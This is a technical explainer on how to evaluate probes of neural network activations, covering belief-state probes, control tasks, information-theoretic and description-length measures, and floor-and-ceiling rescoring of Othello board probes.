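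Accuracy also ignores everything except which state ranks first. The table scores three possible probe outputs against the true belief (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

| Probe's output | Top state | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | 2, correct | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 1, wrong | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 2, correct | 0.271 | 1.06 |

The last output is by far the worst because it presents an uncertain state as nearly certain, yet it scores higher on accuracy than the second. Squared error, R² and the KL divergence avoid this problem. The KL divergence is Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the true belief and q is the probe's output. It is largest when the probe gives almost no probability to a state that is quite likely. It is undefined when a linear regression outputs a negative probability, so researchers have to correct such outputs first.

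These scores need baselines. Abdullah X varied how clearly the tokens reveal the hidden state, and compared the KL (lower is better) of probes on trained networks with that of probes on untrained networks and on the last four tokens alone.

| Tokens reveal the state | R², trained | KL, trained | KL, untrained | KL, last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.93 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
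| Moderately | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Faintly | 0.78 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The untrained networks did about as well as the trained ones, and a probe that saw only four tokens did better, so the high R² values don't show that the networks learned to track beliefs. One likely reason is that a past state's influence shrinks to roughly 17% after four steps in this process, compared with 52% in Mess3, so recent tokens nearly determine the belief. A process in which past states matter for longer is a better test.

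### Later tests of the claim

For Mess3, there is good evidence that the network computes the beliefs in stages. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports a different fractal between the attention layer and the multilayer perceptron. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on older ones, whereas an exact update multiplies the evidence. Under the paper's formula for this sum, AB would give (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which includes a negative probability. The multilayer perceptron then turns the result into something close to the true belief.

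The match may never become exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and the probe's error kept falling along with the prediction error. In one run that was ten times longer than these, the probe's error eventually rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests the network was settling on an encoding close but not identical to the exact beliefs.

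Large language models also encode beliefs about processes that appear only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov processes. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. To check whether next-token predictions could explain this result, they fitted a regression from the true predictions to the beliefs. The activations did better than the predictions in two of the four families of processes. They could not do better in Mess3, and the result depended on the settings in the fourth family. The size of the advantage closely followed the theoretical prediction for each process.

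But part of the high R² has a simpler explanation. Balcells and colleagues also fed the models sequences in which each token depended at most on the previous one. In three of the four families, probes were still surprisingly good at recovering the beliefs an observer would compute from recent tokens, though usually not as good as on the real sequences.

In Jerpelea's experiment, the eight directions formed a ring, and each switch led to a neighbour. The probe's R² was 0.49, compared with 0.41 on the same test documents for a control model trained on text where a switch could lead to any direction. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction in the text, and the remaining 0.08 came from having learned how the directions follow one another.

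None of these scores shows that the network uses the beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares and another by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They then edited the activations along each probe's directions to encode a new belief, and measured how far the network's predictions were from those the new belief implied.

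| Probe | Error in reading the belief | Error after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The more accurate probe was useless for editing. Its weight along each principal direction of the activations is the covariance with the target divided by the variance along that direction, so a tiny covariance can produce an enormous weight where the activations barely vary. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, but changing the activations along it did almost nothing. The ridge penalty prevents such weights by adding a constant to the divisor.

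This looks like a fault in the probe's directions rather than a sign that the network ignores the beliefs. The activations came from the final normalisation step, which usually subtracts the mean and so leaves one direction with no variance. But the ridge probe's success doesn't settle whether the network uses the beliefs. Only the output map follows that step, and in Mess3 the beliefs and the next-token predictions form the same triangle at different sizes, so the edits may have changed the predictions directly.

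Balcells and colleagues inserted a belief into earlier layers of large models, and the models' predictions moved towards those implied by that belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. They acknowledge that the part of the belief that determines the next token could also explain this shift.

### Poker

Othello is a special case of the same framework, since its belief state gives one board a probability of 1. In poker, most of the uncertainty remains until the players show their cards. For *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer based on GPT-2 on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with shared ones on the table. They fitted linear and nonlinear probes.

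| Target | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of a hand, such as a pair | about 80% | about 98% |
| An action, such as a fold or raise, with its token masked | about 80% | about 80% |
| Equity, the chance of winning | not reported | correlation of 0.59 |

The first target involves no uncertainty, because a player's cards and those on the table determine the hand's rank. Two cards make a pair if their ranks match, and a nonlinear probe can check for a match by itself. Kamel and colleagues report no untrained-model baseline, so the nonlinear probe may have computed part of the hand's rank instead of reading it from the activations, which could explain some of the gap between the probes.

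For the second target, Kamel and colleagues replaced the action's token with a gap marker, because the activation could otherwise have carried the answer from the input. Other shortcuts may remain. In their notation, an amount follows a raise and cards follow a showdown, so a probe that reads an activation after those tokens could infer the action from them. The probes did tend to confuse folds with calls, neither of which has anything after it. The network was also trained to fill in such gaps, so this probe partly measures how well the network does the task it was trained on.

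Equity is the only target that depends on hidden cards. For this probe, Kamel and colleagues masked every private card except the first player's. A correlation of 0.59 means that a straight-line fit would explain about 35% of the variance. They also prove that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the belief state's entries:

equity = Σ b(s)v(s)

where b(s) is the probability that the hidden cards are s, and v(s) is the chance of winning if they are. If the activations encoded the belief linearly, a linear probe could therefore read equity too, but they report only a nonlinear one.

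Even a perfect equity score would be weak evidence of a full belief state. Before any shared cards appear, a single opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards, and very different beliefs about those pairs can give the same equity. A stronger test would follow the RRXOR experiment and check whether the activations separate situations with equal equity but different probabilities for the opponent's cards.

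The study also lacks a baseline that uses only the visible information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes one for probes of an opponent's strategy and type, by training a predictor on the game's observable features instead of the model's activations. For poker, the equivalent would be to train the nonlinear probe on the visible cards. If it still identified 98% of hand ranks, the original score would not be evidence that the transformer had computed them.

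## Part-of-speech tagging: control tasks for probes that learn the task

A probe is a trained model, so it can score well on a variable that the network never computed. Researchers developed the standard test for this on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The test is a control task, which uses made-up labels that a probe can predict only by learning them itself. Board probes need other control tasks as well, because a board probe could also compute the board state itself by applying the rules of the game.

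### How a probe can do the work

Suppose a network only passed its input along, so that the activation for "soup" identified the word and nothing more. A probe with enough weights could still learn from its training sentences that "soup" is a noun and "tasted" is a verb. It would tag most new sentences correctly, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. The probe would have sorted the words into grammatical classes itself, so its high score would not show that the network had done so.

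Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In Othello, such a probe would recover the list of moves from the activation and replay the game. The 2022 probes, which had one hidden layer, evidently couldn't do this, since they did poorly on an untrained network, but a deeper probe might be able to.

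### Random tags

To build their control task, Hewitt and Liang started from a collection of Wall Street Journal articles annotated with a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word, they drew one tag at random, in proportion to how common the tags are. They then relabelled every sentence with these tags. If they drew "adverb" for "soup", every "soup" in the training and test data is labelled an adverb.

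Because the tags are random, the network can't have learned them, and the probe has to memorise them. A probe that has memorised the tags can also succeed on the test data, since each word keeps its tag. If every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance on new sentences, and the control wouldn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

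The maximum score is slightly below 100%, because the probe can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data. If 3% of the test words were new and the probe guessed 14% of their tags correctly, the maximum would be 97.4%.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first recurrent layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right:

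97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer raised tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6, and increased the number of weights from about 46,000 to over a million.

The control task measures how much a probe can memorise, not how much it did memorise on the real task, so a selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that the network contributed 4.5 points of accuracy and the probe the rest. The nonlinear probe may have read the real tags from the activation, as the linear one did. But its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of this, because it could have scored almost as high by memorising.

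### Probe size, dropout and training data

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to make probes more selective. The table shows some of their results for tagging.

| Probe | Change | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 40% dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank limited to 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | None | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
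| One hidden layer | 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags but lowered it by 12.2 points on the random ones. (The paper gives the smaller size as 45 in one passage and 10 in the others.) With 10 units, the nonlinear probe has as many weights as the linear probe of rank 10, so the ReLU would account for the whole gap between the nonlinear probe's control score of 80.6% and the linear probe's 64.0%.

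Dropout sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden values to zero during training. It was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it made the nonlinear tagging probes slightly less selective. This makes sense because dropout reduces overfitting, and a probe that memorises each word's tag can still use those tags on new sentences.

Reducing the training data from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400 did help with tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list. It worked less well for the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, where accuracy on the real task dropped significantly.

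The control for that harder task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the control links, a selectivity of −0.7.

Selectivity can also be negative when a network is clearly learning the real task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity at every stage of training for the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, when probes predicted the length or depth of grammatical links. The control labels depended only on the word, which was easy to read from the activations, while length and depth depend more on context. Selectivity still rose steadily during training. Because selectivity depends on how hard the real task is relative to the control task, comparing it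 across tasks can mislead.

Comparisons between layers are more informative because the tasks stay the same. Hewitt and Liang fitted the same linear probe to three sets of activations.

| Activations | Real tags | Selectivity | Random tags (the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 | 75.7% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 71.2% |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 65.2% |

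A probe on layer 2 is barely more accurate than one on the untrained layer. But words are harder to identify from layer 2, so a probe there has less opportunity to rely on memorised tags. Hewitt and Liang infer that it must rely more on something the network learned. The table also shows that control accuracy depends on more than the probe, since the same probe scored from 65% to 76%.

### The objection from information theory

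Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property from an activation and learning the task. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label, R is the activation, H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. A probe's average penalty can't fall below H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so H(T) minus the penalty is a lower bound on the information R carries about T. A more accurate probe usually gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

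Pimentel and colleagues then show that we can learn little about a network from how much information its activations contain about grammar. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Likewise, any network that preserves the list of Othello moves has complete information about the board, so mutual information can't show whether the network computed the board state.

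They also object to control tasks directly. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and assigns the most common tag to new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, although knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising. The random tags also remove ambiguity, because each word has a single tag in the control task, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English.

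Their alternative is a control function c, which removes some of the information in the activation. The quantity of interest is the gain:

I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

If c keeps only the identity of the word, the gain measures how much information the context adds. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context, in eleven languages. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of them, and the gain was at most 9% of H(T). For the grammatical relation between two words, the largest gain was 12%, in English.

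In six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was zero or negative. The true gain can't be negative, because applying a function to an activation never adds information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of fitting probes on limited data. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the estimated gain is accurate when the probe fits equally well with and without the control function.

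The negative estimates also illustrate why researchers limit their probes. What a probe can learn from finite data differs from the information available in principle, and the choice of activation affects this difference. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work define "ease of extraction", but they don't define it themselves. For boards, the relevant measure is how much computation is still needed to get from the activation to the board. Restricting the probe to a linear map limits that computation in a crude but explicit way.

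### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by how few bits it takes to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob. If both have a probe that gives a label the probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to get one.

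With the online code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have been sent. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1

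where K is the number of possible labels, the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and θᵢ are the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, up to 100%.

For example, a dataset might have 10,000 squares with three possible labels each. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 × log₂ 3, or 158 bits, with any probe. A probe that learns fast might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the next 900 squares and 0.99 on the last 9,000. Those blocks take 137 and 130 bits, for a total of about 426. A slower probe with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 needs 900 and 1,368 bits, for a total of about 2,426. Both might reach 99% accuracy after training on all the data, but the slower probe's code is almost six times as long.

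Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

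On layer 1, encoding the real tags took about 0.1 bits per word and encoding the random ones took about 0.55, compared with 5.5 without a probe. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but their code was much longer. Across ten probe designs on layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but the code was always shorter for the real ones. Real tags follow patterns in the word vectors that a probe can learn from a few examples, whereas it has to learn each word's random tag separately.

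Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that don't save enough bits to justify keeping them. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The variational and online codes agreed closely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the online code usually gives the tighter estimate. The online code is also easier to add to an ordinary probe.

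Description length separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger tagging dataset, Voita and Titov found that probes reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online codes were 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 kilobits for the random one.

A short code shows that a probe can learn the labels easily, but not that the network computed them. If an activation simply listed the moves, the labels for whether an Othello square is occupied would still have a short code. Code lengths for board states therefore need the same baselines as accuracies.

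### A probe that failed one control and passed another

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where two standard controls give conflicting results. They probed GPT-2 without a separate classifier by putting a prefix of 200 vectors in front of the sentence and the word in question, and having the network output the tag as its next token. They trained only the prefix.

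| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Nonlinear | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

By selectivity, prompting is the worst of the three probes, because it learned three quarters of the random tags. On an untrained network, however, its accuracy was close to the 12.6% it would get by always giving the most common tag. The other two probes scored much higher on the untrained network, so prompting is the best by this test.

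Li, Cotterell and Sachan resolved the conflict by also running the control task on the untrained network, where prompting's accuracy on the random tags fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. They conclude that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers also suggests. A trained network makes words easier to tell apart, which helps a probe memorise random tags.

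The untrained network isn't a neutral test of this probe either. A prefix works through the network's own layers, so it may need a trained network to work at all. Li, Cotterell and Sachan similarly suggest that the noise in a random network may make it harder for the prefix to learn. Its low score would then show that the probe can't function in an untrained network, not that it learns little by itself.

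A probe's accuracy on an "untrained" model also depends on which weights are randomised. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layer above, and a linear probe scored 96.3%. Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset all of GPT-2's weights, and their linear probe scored 38.8%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend both control tasks and random baselines in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals. They prefer simple probes unless there is a reason for more complexity.

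### Shuffled boards

Hewitt and Liang's method relies on words recurring, but board positions mostly don't recur after the opening. If each distinct board had a random label, a probe would learn nothing it could reuse on new games. Several other ways of making up labels for boards detect different faults.

One control is to pair each game's activations with the boards of another game, move by move. On new games, a probe can predict only what is typical of the other game's board at that stage. Its square accuracy should therefore be no better than guessing each square's most common label at that point in the game. Those guesses were right about 62% of the time in Nanda and colleagues' Othello data. A higher score means information has leaked from the training data into the test data. If the probe does well on its training games but not on new ones, it is overfitting.

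The shuffling has to keep each game's sequence of boards intact so that the control can reveal leaks between training and test data. If a researcher splits individual positions at random, most test positions have a neighbour from the same game in the training data. When the shuffling swaps whole games, that neighbour has nearly the same wrong board as the test position, so a flexible probe can recall it and reveal the leak. Giving every position a board from a different game would hide the leak, because neighbours would have unrelated boards.

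Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used shuffled labels for a different purpose. They studied networks that learn to predict simple physical systems, such as a cart balancing a pole, and split the data by complete episode to prevent leakage. Their control probe received the true state as input, trained on shuffled targets, and was scored on the real ones. Such a probe can learn little except a typical value, so its error is roughly that of a constant guess. The errors of probes on the networks were 0% to 7% of the control's for positions in most conditions, and 3% to 22% for velocities. Dividing by the control's error puts the results on a common scale, but it can't show what a probe computed by itself, because the control never uses the networks' activations.

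### Random labels for moves and turns

The closest equivalent of random word tags is random labels attached to a surface cue, such as the last move. The control task assigns each of Othello's 60 moves a random label for every square, and uses this made-up board as the target whenever that move was the last one. The probe can succeed only by recognising the move and memorising its board.

With only 60 cues, this control is too easy to measure a probe's capacity. A linear probe on 512-dimensional activations can fit any labels for 60 linearly independent vectors. If the last move is easy to read from the activations, control accuracy could approach 100%, and even a probe that reads the real board perfectly would have a selectivity near zero. This low selectivity wouldn't show that the probe had memorised boards, because the last move alone carries little information about the real board. Combining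 the last move with the turn number gives up to 3,600 cues, far more than a linear map on 512 numbers can label arbitrarily. A separate baseline, fitted to the moves themselves, can measure how well such cues predict the real board.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built two controls based on position in a text. They had language models write out their reasoning, took the activation at each token, and inserted it into a run where the same model had to answer directly. A linear probe predicted from the activation whether the answer would be correct. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position.

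The "origin" control gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label, keeping the overall success rate the same. A probe can solve it only by identifying positions and memorising their labels. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between the labels and the particular question, so a probe can learn only how often each position succeeds.

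The table gives averages over 25 tasks. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, for which chance is 0.5. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control tests most directly for the shortcut. For Llama, using each position's success rate raises a probe's score from 0.5 to about 0.55, so position explains little of the 0.836. The origin control shows that the probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions to some extent, but its score on them is well below its real score.

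Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, but a positive value doesn't mean that the probe worked. Qwen's probe scored 0.524 on a task about causal judgements, which is almost at chance. Its selectivity was 0.042 within position and −0.021 against the origin control.

### Boards under a false rule

Random and shuffled labels can't detect a probe that applies the rules of the game. Such a probe would do badly on random labels, which follow no rules, and well on real boards, so its selectivity would be high even if the activation contained only a list of moves. Detecting it requires control labels that follow rules the network never learned.

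*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) uses this kind of control for a language model trained on computer programs. The researchers changed the meanings of some of the programming language's operations, recomputed the program's state at each step, and trained a second probe to predict these altered states from the same activations. If the activations hold only a record of the program's text, a probe has to compute the state itself, and it should be able to learn the new meanings too. If they hold the original state, the second probe has to derive the altered state from it, which should be harder.

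No published study of Othello or chess probes appears to have used this control, but it would be easy to build. A researcher could replay the same games with a different flip rule and fit a new probe of the same design to the resulting boards. One option is the NoMidFlip rule from *MetaOthello*, which flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Some moves in the real games would be illegal on the new boards, so the program should place the disc anyway and flip whatever the new rule allows.

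The true and false boards will agree on many squares, which lowers selectivity. NoMidFlip changes nothing when a trapped line has one or two discs, and it never changes which squares are occupied. Suppose the two boards agree on 85% of squares. A probe that only read the true board would be right on 99% of squares for the real task and about 85% for the control. Its selectivity would be only 14 points, even though it had computed no flips. On the squares where the boards differ, the same probe would be right about 99% of the time for the true board and almost never for the false one. Selectivity should therefore be computed only on those squares.

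The false rule should also be about as hard to compute as the true one. A rule under which discs never flip would be a poor choice, because the false board could be easier for the probe to compute than the real one.

This control has an advantage over probing an untrained network because both probes use the same activations. An untrained network may make the moves easier or harder to read than the trained network does. If the trained network has discarded the early moves, the false-rule probe will fail for lack of input, but then the real probe couldn't have replayed the game from the moves either.

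The control can still miss a probe that finishes a computation the network started. Suppose the activation encoded which discs each move traps under the true rule, but not the resulting colours. A nonlinear probe might work out the true board from this and fail on the false one, so it would pass the control even though the network had never computed the board. A linear probe is much less able to do this, so there is reason to prefer one even when a nonlinear probe passes.

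## Othello re-scored: what the move list already gives away

Control tasks measure what a probe can learn by itself, but a probe can also score well because its target is easy to guess from the moves. In Othello, you can label most squares correctly by giving each disc its original colour. Garg measured how much of the published Othello scores this shortcut can explain.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

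Garg compares each probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score anyone could get from a restricted description of the input, O, which leaves out the computation of interest. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, I. For a numerical target T, both are shares of variance explained:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

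Var(T | O) is the uncertainty about T that remains given O, and E averages it over the data. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe did no better than the simple inputs, and a U of 1 means it recovered everything the full input determines. U is negative when the probe does worse than the simple inputs. For labels such as disc colours, Garg uses accuracy instead of variance explained.

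The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, because a program that replays the moves gets every square right. Forced passes don't change this, since the program can compute them from the rules. In poker, the ceiling for an opponent's cards would be far below 1.

### Three floors for Othello

Garg ran the network that Li and colleagues had trained on 1,000 new games of random legal moves. Eight positions per game and 64 squares per position gave 512,000 examples, which Garg split by game. The floors come from three descriptions of the square in question, each of which includes the one before:

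- **Position:** the move number and which square it is.
- **Recency:** also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move.
- **Placement:** also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how many moves ago.

For each description, Garg fitted linear models, neural networks and boosted decision trees, and chose among them using separate games. The position floor was 0.62, which matches the 61.8% from Nanda and colleagues' most-common-colour baseline.

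The placement description describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped. A model fitted to it doesn't simulate flips, but it can learn how often a disc of a given age on a given square has changed colour. Its overall accuracy is 0.80. This includes empty squares, which make up 46% of the total and are easy to identify from the description. On occupied squares, its accuracy is 64%.

The table gives U for three probes. For black and white, the linear probe has an accuracy of 0.745 and the nonlinear probe has an accuracy of 0.892. For mine and theirs, the linear probe has an accuracy of 0.986.

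| Floor | Accuracy of the floor | U, black/white, linear | U, black/white, nonlinear | U, mine/theirs, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Recency | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Placement | 0.80 (0.81 for mine/theirs) | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The last row works out as follows. (Garg gives the floors to two decimals, and the third is inferred from the reported values of U.)

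- **Black/white, linear:** (0.745 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = −0.30
- **Black/white, nonlinear:** (0.892 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.45
- **Mine/theirs, linear:** (0.986 − 0.814) / (1 − 0.814) = 0.92

### What the scores imply for the original claims

Garg attributes the linear black/white probe's accuracy to disc placement because the probe does worse than a model that only uses who played where and when. A linear black/white accuracy of 75% is therefore not evidence that the network computes flips. This fits Li and colleagues' reading, since they never based their claim about the board on linear probes.

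Their claim rested on the nonlinear probes, and the low U of 0.45 for these probes seems to mostly reflect a shortage of training data. Garg trained them on only about 4,700 positions per square, and notes that this makes their accuracies, and so U, lower bounds. Nanda and colleagues report 98.7% accuracy for a nonlinear black/white probe on the same network, and putting that figure into the formula gives a U of about 0.93. This is only a rough estimate, because the two accuracies come from different samples of games. More data would probably not lift the linear probe above the placement floor, since the best linear accuracy Li and colleagues found at any layer was 79.6%, slightly below it.

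A nonlinear probe with a high U may also have finished the computation itself. This is less of a concern for the linear mine/theirs probe, which recovers 92% of the headroom despite the small training set. It must be classifying at least 97% of the occupied squares correctly, compared with 65% for the placement floor. The re-scoring therefore supports Nanda and colleagues' claim that the network encodes the board linearly in relative terms.

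### How headroom vanishes

A probe can be evidence of a computation only if there is headroom, and Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose the target T depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, which the network must infer from the rest of its input, X. In Othello, Z would be the history of flips.

When the target doesn't depend on Z, the floor rises to the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. Corner squares are an example. A disc in a corner can't be flipped, because it can't have discs on both sides of it along any line, so it keeps its original colour for the rest of the game. Knowing who placed it is enough to know its colour, so the placement floor for corners is 1. A probe that labelled every corner correctly would provide no evidence that the network computes flips.

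The input may also stop revealing Z, a problem called weak identification, and the ceiling then falls to the level of the floor. Suppose game records listed the squares each player played, but not the order of the moves. We would still know who placed each disc, but the order affects which discs flip, so even a perfect reasoner would be unsure of some colours. A probe could then score poorly even if the network had inferred everything the record allowed.

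Each mechanism has its own bound on the headroom:

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

L(O) limits how fast T can change as Z changes, and M limits how much T can change in total. MI(X; Z | O) is the information that X adds about Z once O is known, measured in nats (natural-log units). The first bound is close to zero if T barely responds to Z, and the second is close to zero if X adds almost no information about Z.

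Raw scores can therefore mislead when researchers compare a probe across datasets. Garg trained transformers to estimate an effect from several noisy studies. The right weight for each study depends on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer. On a new kind of data with noisier studies, the variance explained by a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 64% to 40%. Garg could calculate both reference points exactly in this setting, and the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network was recovering about the same share of a much smaller gap between floor and ceiling, although the raw scores alone could suggest that its representation had broken down.

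### How much depends on the choice of floor

The linear black/white probe recovers a third of the headroom above the position floor but falls below the placement floor. Both results are valid because the comparisons test different things. Comparing with the position floor tests whether the activation contains anything beyond the stage of the game, while comparing with the placement floor tests whether it contains anything beyond who played where. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several nested floors when no single choice is natural.

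The placement floor could also be stronger. It describes only one square at a time, so it leaves out the neighbouring discs that determine whether a disc gets trapped. Garg acknowledges that a floor that roughly approximated flips would be higher. If such a floor reached 0.90, U for the linear mine/theirs probe would drop to 0.86, and at 0.95 it would drop to 0.72. The 92% figure would then be too high, though the conclusion about that probe would still hold.

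There is no obvious place to stop adding information to O. A list of when each square was played is the move list in another form, so it determines the whole board. If O contained that list for all 64 squares, the true floor would be 1, leaving no headroom. Any gap a researcher still measured would come from the limits of the models used to estimate the floor, so the choice of those models would matter as much as the choice of inputs.

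Underestimating the floor inflates U because the probe gets credit for what simple inputs could have predicted. Underestimating the ceiling also inflates U for any probe above the floor, because the headroom looks smaller than it is. Othello's ceiling is known exactly, so it can't be underestimated.

When the headroom is small, a small difference in accuracy can change U a lot. Garg also re-scored probes that read a user's level of education from a chatbot's activations. A model given only the wording of the conversation was right 97% of the time and the probe 96%, and this difference of about one percentage point produced a U of −0.24. Comparing the raw scores, as Garg does, is better in such cases.

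### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe with a floor can also undervalue an activation that complements the simple inputs. Suppose an activation records only which discs no longer have their original colour and what colour they are now. A probe on this activation alone might well score below the placement floor, because it would have no information about the other discs. But together with a list of who placed each disc, the activation would determine the whole board.

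Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by giving the baseline to the probe as well. They train one probe on the baseline B joined to the activation h, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, and take the difference in performance:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The activation now only has to supply what B lacks. In the example of the corrections, the difference would equal the full headroom.

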